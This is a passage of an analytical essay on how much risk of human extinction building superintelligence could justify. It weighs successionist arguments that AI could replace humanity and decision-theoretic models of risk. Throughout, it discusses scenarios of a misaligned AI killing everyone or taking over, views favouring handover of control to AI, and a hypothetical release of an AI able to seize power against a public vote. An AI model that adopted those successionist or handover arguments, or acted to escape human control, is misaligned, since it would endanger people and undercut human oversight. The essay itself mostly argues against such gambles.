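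This is a good reason not to stop all technological progress, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is worth a large risk. Safer technologies make people richer too, and richer people have less to gain from gambling their lives on more wealth, for the same reason that they are willing to pay more for safety. A society that could double its income by safer means before building superintelligence would have good reason to do so, as long as background risk stayed low in the meantime.

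## Would it matter if AI carried civilisation on without us?

The economic models give extinction a value of zero. But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might build a civilisation of its own. Successionists think such a civilisation could be worth a great deal. If they are right, we have less to lose by building superintelligence than the models imply.

We can allow for this by putting a value on whatever follows extinction. The acceptable-risk threshold against never building superintelligence is then

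(value after success − value without superintelligence) ÷ (value after success − value of what follows extinction).

The next table applies this to the first example, where the world without superintelligence was worth 100 and the world after a success was worth 150. As before, building now carries a 10% risk, while building later carries a 4% risk and loses 3 units from the wait.

| What follows extinction | Its value | Threshold against never building | Value of building now | Value of building later |
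|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that suffer | −50 | 25% | 130 | 139 |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 33% | 135 | 141 |
| A fairly good AI civilisation | 60 | 56% | 141 | 143.4 |
| One as good as the human world without superintelligence | 100 | 100% | 145 | 145 |
| A better one | 120 | any risk | 147 | 145.8 |

The prospect of a good AI successor to humanity makes it much easier to justify building superintelligence rather than never building it, but does less to justify building it now rather than later. In this example, waiting is still better unless the AIs' civilisation would be worth more than the whole human world without superintelligence.

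So successionists need to say what would make an AI civilisation valuable. Some of them care about intelligence and others about wellbeing.

### Passing on intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would be proud to have intelligent machines as their descendants. Richard Sutton has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and said that most species eventually go extinct.

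Google co-founder Larry Page seems to hold a similar view, though we know this only from other people's accounts. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* adds that Page accused someone who disagreed of "speciesism", or treating life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon.

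Their reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. Evolution tends towards greater intelligence, and AI is the next step.
2. More intelligent beings will sooner or later replace less intelligent ones.
3. So we should welcome our replacement, or at least not resist it.

Premise 1 is doubtful, because evolution has no particular direction. Tapeworms, for example, evolved from ancestors that had guts and lived independently. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Everyone is going to die, but that isn't a reason to welcome a murderer or refuse medicine. If AI is bound to replace us eventually, it still matters whether it does so next year or in a million years.

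Guillaume Verdon helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He says that staying attached to the human form is counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". This is probably true, but it isn't a reason to seek that increase.

Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to make paperclips. It works out the laws of physics, crosses the galaxy and turns every planet it finds into paperclips. It may be the most intelligent thing ever to exist, and it uses a huge amount of energy. Someone who valued only intelligence and its growth should be pleased with this. Hardly anyone would be pleased, for much the same reason that few people think a couple should have another child just because the child could reason.

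Some accelerationists reply that we needn't worry about a universe full of unconscious machines, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They have no good evidence for this. By replying this way, they also concede that consciousness matters, which means they want to pass on more than intelligence.

Sutton's comparison of AIs to children is more appealing. He asked the journalist whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they have a good idea of what kind of creature a child will be, and having a child doesn't put eight billion other people in danger. A better comparison is a couple who use an untested procedure to conceive a child that might be a genius or might kill everyone in their city. Their neighbours would have reason to object.

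Sutton's view is also conditional. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he said that human extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back" and it could be better without them. To apply this test, we have to know what makes one universe better than another, and most people's answer involves wellbeing.

### Passing on happiness

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the boldest academic case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). In outline:

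1. If we can make the future much better at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. Before long, we will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
3. With the planet's resources, such beings could have much better lives than our own descendants would.
4. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

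People who hold a person-affecting view will reject premise 1 if it covers beings who don't exist yet. The argument is hard to reject on the total view, but it doesn't support risking extinction to build superintelligence. Premise 2 assumes that people can choose exactly what the artificial beings will be like, and if they could, there would be little danger of an AI killing everyone against its makers' wishes. The argument also requires that what we sacrifice be comparatively small, which rules out a massacre.

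*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, introduces the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human does from the same resources. A digital mind might qualify because it could think thousands of times faster than we do, run on a little electricity, copy itself in minutes, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom write that in the long run "total well-being would be much greater" if super-beneficiaries populated the world in place of life as we know it.

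Critics of utilitarianism have long used a similar being, the utility monster, as an objection. If one creature enjoyed everything a million times more than anyone else, utilitarians would apparently have to give it all our food and let us starve. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources to show that we may not face such a stark choice:

| Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans | How good on the total view | How good for humans |
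|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Very poor | Best |
| 100% | None | Best | Worst |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

The last division is good for humans because settling space could make civilisation far richer. If resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% of them would be a hundred times everything humanity has today. Extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot, so humans would lose little by giving up the rest. Shulman and Bostrom favour this compromise partly because nobody knows which moral view is right.

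AI Frontiers describes the human share as "a terrarium", and argues that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That is probably true of strict total utilitarians. But the compromise shows that this choice is much rarer than it seems, because keeping every human alive and rich would take almost none of the AIs' resources. Shulman and Bostrom's division also requires somebody to enforce it, because a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to leave us even a ten-thousandth of what it took.

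### Does a valuable successor remove the reason to wait?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes the argument that bears most directly on how much risk to accept. He says that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy and that he doesn't want an AI to replace him. But he thinks effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, are wrong to treat extinction by AI like extinction by an asteroid:

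1. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, so all the value of the long future would be lost.
2. An AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation among the stars.
3. We have no good reason, apart from favouring our own species, to expect this civilisation to be worth less than a human one.
4. So extinction by AI would be terrible for the people who died, but it wouldn't destroy the value of the long future.
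5. So we shouldn't make people now alive pay an enormous price to reduce the risk slightly.

If this is right, Bostrom's astronomical waste argument no longer supports waiting, and we should decide mainly by what is best for people now alive. Barnett thinks many of them would be better off if AI were developed faster, because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. He suggests that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have a good personal reason to speed up AI development.

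But premise 3 has to be almost exactly right. In the earlier example of a fifty-year wait, the cut in risk was worth a delay of 90 million years on the total view, assuming that nothing of value follows extinction. If the AIs' civilisation would be worth 99% as much as ours, the cut in risk is still worth a delay of 900,000 years. The fifty-year wait stops being worthwhile only if the AIs' civilisation would be at least as good as ours, or worse by no more than about one part in two million.

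Barnett argues that we have no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better than a human one, so we should suspend judgement. AIs might be kinder than humans, who keep billions of animals on factory farms, or they might be much worse. Suspending judgement is reasonable when we can't investigate a question. But not knowing which civilisation would be better is different from thinking they would be equally good on average. When so much depends on the answer, not knowing it is a reason to wait and use the time to find out.

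If humanity survives, it could still create vast numbers of digital minds and take care to make them happy. The comparison is therefore between a future in which people can choose which minds to create and one controlled by whichever AI killed everyone. Even someone who cares only about happiness should want people to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. Otherwise the superintelligence will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, and these probably won't include anybody's happiness.

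### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

An AI civilisation can contain wellbeing only if the AIs are conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If such a society replaced us, it would have no value in terms of wellbeing, however large it grew.

Many philosophers are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. David Chalmers supports a view of this kind with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in your brain, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. Your behaviour stays the same throughout. If chips can't support consciousness, your experience must either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, or fade away while you sincerely insist that nothing has changed.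 Both seem unlikely, so you would probably still be conscious at the end.

Others think consciousness depends on biology. John Searle, the best-known philosopher to hold this view, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and thought that a simulation of a mind needn't be conscious either. Chalmers's case is a good reply, because the chips actually do the neurons' work in a living person. But it shows at most that *some* machines could be conscious. A superintelligence might do brilliant science by methods unlike a brain's, and we can't tell from Chalmers's case whether such a machine would feel anything.

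Asking an AI whether it has feelings won't tell us much. Today's systems learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain and joy, so we should expect them to talk about feelings whether or not they have any. AI Frontiers says evidence is emerging that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but acknowledges that this isn't conclusive. Even if some AIs were conscious, AIs competing for resources might stop making conscious minds if these turned out to be slower or more expensive to run.

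Barnett points out that many effective altruists are functionalists who expect AIs to be conscious, so they can't consistently dismiss an AI civilisation on the grounds that it would feel nothing. This is a fair point against people who are certain that it would feel nothing, but people who are unsure can still value it less. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious, their civilisation is worth half as much on average as one that we know to be conscious.

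### Would it want anything worth having?

A civilisation made by conscious AIs could still be worthless. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish from the question of whether we should welcome its success. An AI that fills the galaxy with paperclips could be conscious and content, but its happiness would be the only good thing in that galaxy. Christiano thinks that what an AI wants matters much more for the long future than whether it has feelings.

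He calls an AI whose success we should welcome a "good successor". Knowing how to build one would provide some insurance, because losing control to it would be much less of a disaster. But he warns that people may sympathise with AIs too easily, especially AIs designed to win them over. He also worries about losing control, and in September 2026 he warned that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

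There is some reason for hope, because an AI that learned from human writing might pick up human values along the way. But the AI we need to consider here isn't a typical one. It is one that has killed everyone. An AI that cared about the wellbeing of conscious beings in general would normally care about ours, and it could keep us alive for a tiny fraction of its resources. So the fact that it killed us would be strong evidence that it wasn't a good successor. (There are exceptions. It might have killed us by accident, or it might be a strict utilitarian that wanted the last 0.01%.)

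Together, these doubts lower the value we should expect from a civilisation of AIs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI and any minds it creates are conscious. If they are, suppose there is a 30% chance of a good civilisation worth 100, a 60% chance of something worth 0, and a 10% chance of widespread misery worth −100. The average is then 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10, and the highest extinction risk worth accepting, if the alternative is never building AI, rises only from 33% to 36%. A more hopeful person might put the chance of consciousness at 90%, of a good civilisation at 80% and of misery at 5%, which gives an average of 67.5 and a threshold of 61%. I doubt anyone can prove the hopeful person wrong, but the lower figures are much easier to believe of an AI that has killed everyone.

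### Is it wrong to side with humans?

Even if we somehow knew that our successors would be conscious, wise and happy, many people would still want humanity to survive. Bernard Williams, whose work Finneron-Burns drew on for her appeal to human kinship, imagined aliens who come to Earth and conclude, after careful and impartial thought, that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed to help them would be "Which side are you on?"

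Page would presumably call this speciesism. The charge would be serious if the AIs already existed, since it would be wrong to torture a conscious AI for fun, or to delete it on a whim, just because it was made of silicon. But someone who declines to build a superintelligence isn't mistreating any existing being, and is no more prejudiced than a couple who don't want to follow a stranger's plan for a perfect child.

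This reply fails on the total view, because beings who might exist count as much as those who do. Total utilitarians can also say that people have often felt loyal to their own race or nation and done terrible things as a result. AI Frontiers recommends a view called Eigenism, on which people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. Some effective altruists have objected that white people often feel more closely connected to other white people, and that nobody should conclude from this that racism is right.

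This is a good objection to letting feelings of connection settle how much everyone matters. It is a weaker objection to ordinary loyalty, which has limits. Parents may spend more on their own child's birthday than on a stranger's life-saving medicine, and most of us forgive them, but they may not kill the stranger to get their child a kidney. Loyalty would likewise be a poor excuse for enslaving trillions of happy AIs, even if humans could survive only by doing so. But refusing to gamble our lives on creating those AIs is well within the limits of loyalty.

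Loyalty is also compatible with a lot of change. If our great-grandchildren chose to gradually replace parts of their brains with something more durable, *Homo sapiens* might eventually disappear, but we could still think of the people who came afterwards as our family.

### The people who would be killed

Barnett compares replacement by AI to the replacement of one human generation by the next, since in both cases one group of intelligent beings disappears and another carries civilisation on. But our parents usually die of old age after choosing to have us, and we don't kill them. The comparison would be good if people grew old peacefully and freely chose to leave the world to artificial children, but it fits very badly if an AI kills eight billion people, most of whom wanted to go on living.

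Barnett agrees that those deaths would be terrible. The continuation argument is about how much else extinction would destroy, so it can't make the deaths any less bad.

This also limits how far successionists can use Bostrom's calculations for people now alive. On a strictly person-affecting view, AIs that don't exist yet have no moral weight, so the prospect of an excellent successor doesn't raise Bostrom's thresholds. Total utilitarians get the most comfort from a successor, but they also have the most reason to wait until they can choose a good one.

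### Do people at AI companies believe this?

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accused utilitarians at AI companies of endangering humanity in *Suicidal Compassion*. He grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. But he worries that if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs, some would accept the risk of extinction.

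The accusation seems too broad. Most versions of the total view favour waiting for safer AI, so a utilitarian who rushed ahead would need some further reason, such as Barnett's. But one of Hendrycks's examples avoids this objection. He imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might think this would lock in a poor future, and so release an AI that could take over. The alternative to the gamble is then close to never building, rather than waiting. In the earlier example of the total view, the acceptable risk was 99% when the alternative was never building. So a total utilitarian might accept a very large risk in a case like this.

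It is harder to say how many such people there are. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who thinks about 5% of people who work in AI believe that AI will be fitter for survival than we are and that we should embrace going extinct. He thinks about 10% believe that "AI will be morally superior to humans" and that the universe would be better if it replaced us.

Hendrycks doesn't say how Critch reached these two figures, but Critch explained a similar estimate in his 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. These conversations weren't a survey, and the colleagues who talk to Critch about extinction may not be typical. Hendrycks also treats the 10%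 as a measure of utilitarianism, but someone could think that AIs will be kinder and more honest than humans without believing that only total wellbeing counts.

Critch thinks that even a small minority of people who don't mind human extinction could be dangerous. He puts the chance that AI leads to our extinction at about 85%. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first powerful systems, and the other 50 to a slower process in which industries stop serving humans, helped along by such people. One commenter replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the difficulty would be convincing them that it was coming. This reply is sensible as long as those people keep their power, but Critch expects them to lose it.

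The rest of Hendrycks's evidence is mixed. He lists friendships and marriages between leaders at Anthropic and prominent effective altruists, which are very weak evidence of what anyone would do. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, saying that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". But as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Stronger evidence comes from the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they would be more likely to get important moral questions right.

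Effective altruists who discussed the essay online said that their movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. They also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes a conclusion it leads to, and one of them noted that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Both replies are fair, though the first doesn't show what effective altruists would do if they came to think that AIs would make better use of the universe than humans.

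Michael Druggan, who left Musk's company xAI after posting about his views, openly accepted the risk of extinction. He said that ideally humans would live peacefully alongside superintelligence, and that he didn't consider extinction good in itself, but he thought superintelligence was so valuable that the risk was worth taking.

### Is "successionism" too narrow a word?

Émile Torres thinks the focus on people like Druggan spares others the criticism they deserve. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley favours human extinction in a different form. Successionists want new, independent AIs to displace us, while many others want to become the successors themselves by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks ordinary humans would then die out, because beings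 vastly more capable than us would see no point in sharing resources with us.

Torres is right that replacement can happen in more than one way. Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) describes how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes, and added that he wanted technology to transform people's hearts, minds and bodies.

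But it is misleading to call everyone who hopes for such changes a pro-extinctionist. As evidence about Dario Amodei, Torres cites his writing that AI might let people live much longer, and that digital minds might someday help humanity go beyond its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Torres predicts that enhanced people would get rid of everyone else, but Amodei may disagree. To someone deciding how much risk to accept, it matters a great deal whether people live on in a new form or an AI kills them.

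Musk is harder to interpret. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, though Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

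The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks successionism is uncommon, even in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she is more concerned about "handover", in which people survive but let a benevolent AI decide the future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That is far higher than either of Critch's figures. Handover is easy to confuse with successionism, but someone may support handover because they think it is the best way to keep everyone alive.

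The dispute about handover became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Williams doesn't believe him, and thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from his earlier writing. Amodei was answering Mills's report, not Hendrycks, so we can't infer from his denial how much risk of extinction he would accept for the sake of what AI could do.

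## Is expected value the right guide when everything is at stake?

Most of the thresholds so far come from comparing expected values. This makes sense for an insurance company, which sells thousands of policies and can count on its gains and losses averaging out. But if humanity builds superintelligence and goes extinct as a result, nobody will be left to try again, so a favourable average is less reassuring.

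### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen describes a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. He asks Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepts, provided that the two Earths can't interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. When Cowen suggests that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replies that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

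Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Earths after an unbroken run of wins | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, expected value has risen by 22% and everyone is almost certainly dead. Many people think this shows that expected value can't be the right guide.

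Defenders of expected value have some good replies. The gamble is only barely favourable, so even a slight doubt about the prize is a reason to refuse. If the second Earth were worth 4% less than the first, playing would lower expected value. The prize is also easy to underrate. A thousand Earths don't feel much better to us than ten, but they would hold a hundred times as many people, whose lives would matter as much to them as ours do to us.

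It is harder to say when the player should stop. By expected value, one more round is always better than stopping, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Nobody could play for ever, and anyone who fixes the number of rounds in advance gets the odds in the table, but a defender of expected value still has to recommend ten rounds over one, and twenty over ten.

Superintelligence may be a single gamble, on much better terms than Cowen's. In the original example, building it raised expected value by 35% but carried a 10% risk of extinction. People who accepted this gamble would presumably accept another on the same terms, perhaps to build a still more powerful AI. After ten such gambles, expected value would be about 20 times as high, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be 35%.

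Cowen (2024) reports in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* that in March 2024, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, the judge described him as "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth. The fraud doesn't refute expected value as a guide, since a careful calculation would also have counted against stealing customers' money.

The usual argument for maximising expected value, even when gains and losses won't average out, rests on a few plausible rules of consistent choice. As Mogensen explains, these rules require people to maximise expected *utility*, which here measures how strongly they prefer an outcome, not how much good it contains. Someone can follow all the rules and still think a second Earth is worth much less than the first. When a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the rules even imply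 that utility must have a ceiling, although there is no obvious ceiling on how much wellbeing the universe could hold.

### A ceiling on utility

Suppose utility can never go above 200, and an outcome of value *v* has utility 200*v*/(*v* + 100). The world without superintelligence then has a utility of 100, as before, but each extra unit of value adds less utility than the last.

| Value after success | Threshold by expected value | Threshold with the ceiling |
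|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 45% |
| Unlimited | Any risk short of certainty | 50% |

The ceiling of 200 is arbitrary, but under any ceiling there is some level of extinction risk that no prize can justify, however wonderful. Jones's planner had a ceiling on the value of consumption, which is why infinite wealth justified so little risk.

A ceiling on utility can make our choices depend on events nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that the importance of helping people here could depend on how well things once went in remote galaxies. In the first row of the table, suppose that thriving aliens somewhere already account for 900 units of value, whatever we do. Humanity's choice is then close to the ceiling, where extra value adds little utility, so the threshold rises from 17% to 30%. It is hard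 to believe that the welfare of these aliens could justify taking a bigger risk with our own lives.

The 900 units could equally lie in humanity's past. If value has a ceiling, "we've had a good run" becomes a reason to gamble, though a strange one, which it was not when we used expected value. The implications may be stranger still if the universe is full of suffering, because on one natural version of the view that Mogensen describes, people should avoid risks when the world as a whole is good and seek them when it is bad.

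### Giving more weight to the worst

A person can dislike risk without thinking that extra goods are worth less. Lara Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, shows how people's attitudes to risk bear on whether they should support a charity that does a little good for certain or one that might do a lot. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the values of the outcomes alone and changes how much weight they get. If a gamble has two possible results and *p* is the chance of the better one, it is worth

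worse result + *r*(*p*) × (better result − worse result).

The risk function *r* turns the probability into a weight. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of the better result gets a weight of only 25%.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

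| Risk function | What a 50% chance of 100 birds is worth | Threshold for superintelligence in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 50 birds | 33% |
| *p*<sup>1.5</sup> | 35 birds | 24% |
| *p*² | 25 birds | 18% |
| *p*<sup>2.6</sup> | 16 birds | 14% |

The last row represents about the most caution Buchak thinks is reasonable. Even someone that cautious would take a 10% risk of extinction if the only alternative were never building superintelligence. With *p*², however, building now is worth about 122 and building later about 135, so the advantage of waiting grows from 6 units to nearly 14.

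Anyone with even a slight dislike of risk would refuse Cowen's game. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, this theory still allows a big enough prize to justify a gamble, however small the chance of success. With *p*², a 1% chance of success counts as 0.01%, so a world more than 10,000 times as good would justify the risk.

The table also leaves open whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers on one rope, whose leader must decide without consulting the others whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the attitudes of the more cautious should count for more. Buchak goes further and holds that if we don't know someone's attitude, we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as is reasonable. Pettigrew finds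 this too strict, because a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think nuclear power is too dangerous.

Buchak also discusses ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. This matters for AI because estimates of the risk vary widely. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. The midpoint is about 20%, below the original threshold of 33%, but a person who dislikes ambiguity will give extra weight to the 40% and may refuse the gamble.

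### Can caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew mainly argues that a dislike of risk may be a reason to want humanity to end. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 |
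| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

By expected value, survival is much better than extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Now apply the risk function *p*<sup>1.5</sup>. The weight of the happy future is (10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the miserable future is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 15 in 100 million. So the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, and a moderately cautious donor should give money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. In outline:

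1. We should give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.
2. The worst outcome is a long future full of misery, and extinction is much less bad.
3. Extinction would prevent that future.
4. So, if we are cautious enough, we should prefer extinction, even though the future is good on average.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with his starting values, but he stays neutral himself.

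Whatever we make of the argument, it doesn't support gambling on superintelligence. Premise 3 is plausible if the last people simply grow old and die. But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and could fill the galaxy with suffering minds. Mogensen makes this point, and adds that human values are easier to predict than those of a misaligned AI. In Pettigrew's model, the chance of a miserable future is only one in ten million. A cautious person who thinks an AI takeover would be more likely than that to lead to widespread misery should want to keep humans in charge.

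Pettigrew also asks whether the value of civilisation could make survival the better choice. Art and science would make the happy future better, and their absence wouldn't make the miserable future worse. With a risk weighting of *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, survival is better if these goods make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable as its happiness alone. With *p*<sup>1.6</sup>, even eight times isn't enough. He doubts that intelligent beings add value merely by existing, because in the miserable future they would never do the things that make intelligence worth having.

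Mogensen also replies that if we care about the whole universe, we already face an enormous gamble, because we don't know whether life elsewhere is mostly happy or mostly miserable. He supposes a 20% chance that life elsewhere contains a million times as much happiness as Pettigrew's best future, and a 20% chance that it contains an equal amount of suffering. What happens on Earth then has little effect on how bad the worst case is, and survival is the better option even with a risk function of *p*<sup>21</sup>. The calculation is correct, but it is less convincing than the point about AI because it makes the value of human survival depend on aliens again.

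### Tiny chances of enormous value

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of failing. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at slightly worse odds, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and she dies that night.

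They prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *timid*: at some point, no gain, however large, can justify a tiny extra risk.
- It is *reckless*: a big enough prize, however unlikely, is better than any good thing we could have for certain.
- It is *non-transitive*: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first isn't better than the third.

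A theory that puts a ceiling on utility is timid, and expected value without a ceiling is reckless. A reckless person can also prefer a gamble to every outcome it could produce. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of producing two Earths, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would give up any number of Earths she had won to play again.

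*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts recklessness. In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 could either save one person from malaria or pay for research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He thinks the research is better. Most people intuitively disagree, but he cites evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. Many people also thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects recklessness must let events in ancient Egypt affect their choices. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends a version of this argument against newer objections.

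The evidence about the operation is a good reason to take a 1% chance of extinction seriously. But recklessness is no help in deciding whether to build AI, because both sides can use it. Suppose the future could hold 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, over a hundred million times as many as are alive today. An opponent of AI could use this to justify any sacrifice for a trivial gain in safety. An enthusiast could reply that there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that only a superintelligence built this decade would find a way for minds to outlast the stars, making room for 10<sup>60</sup> lives. The opponent could then propose an even larger number, and the outcome would depend on who imagined the largest one rather than on anything either side had learned about AI.

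In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas that we can do without formal decision theory when it gives bad results, as people did for most of history. This is sensible advice about one-in-a-trillion chances, but it is less clear that we can set the theory aside when the risk is 10%, about the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice.

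Others would ignore any probability below some cutoff. This can go badly wrong when small risks add up. If companies ignored every risk below one in a million, they could carry out a million training runs that each had a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. The total risk would be about 39%.

### Everyone together, or one person in ten

A 10% chance that everyone dies has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 10% of people. If the victims are chosen at random, each person's chance of dying is also the same. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, his planner treats the two as equivalent. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom*, a purely selfish person cares only about the sum of the risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else.

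Calculating expected deaths is a useful check on risks that sound small. The physicist Adrian Kent's paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses fears that a particle collider in New York might destroy the Earth. Kent argues that if an experiment certain to kill a given number of people would be unacceptable, so is a risk of catastrophe with the same number of expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Kent treats this as a minimum standard, because a catastrophe might be worse than the same number of separate deaths.

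There is good reason to think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones's planner cares about future people, but the model keeps the birth rate constant, so a population that loses a tenth of its members remains permanently a tenth smaller than it would have been. That loses 10% of the future, as a 10% chance of extinction does on average. Real populations can recover, as Europe's did within a few centuries of the Black Death. Suppose people now alive account for 1% of all the value at stake and their descendants for the rest. If the population recovers fully, killing a tenth of people now loses 0.1% of the total, while a 10% chance of extinction loses 10% on average, a hundred times as much.

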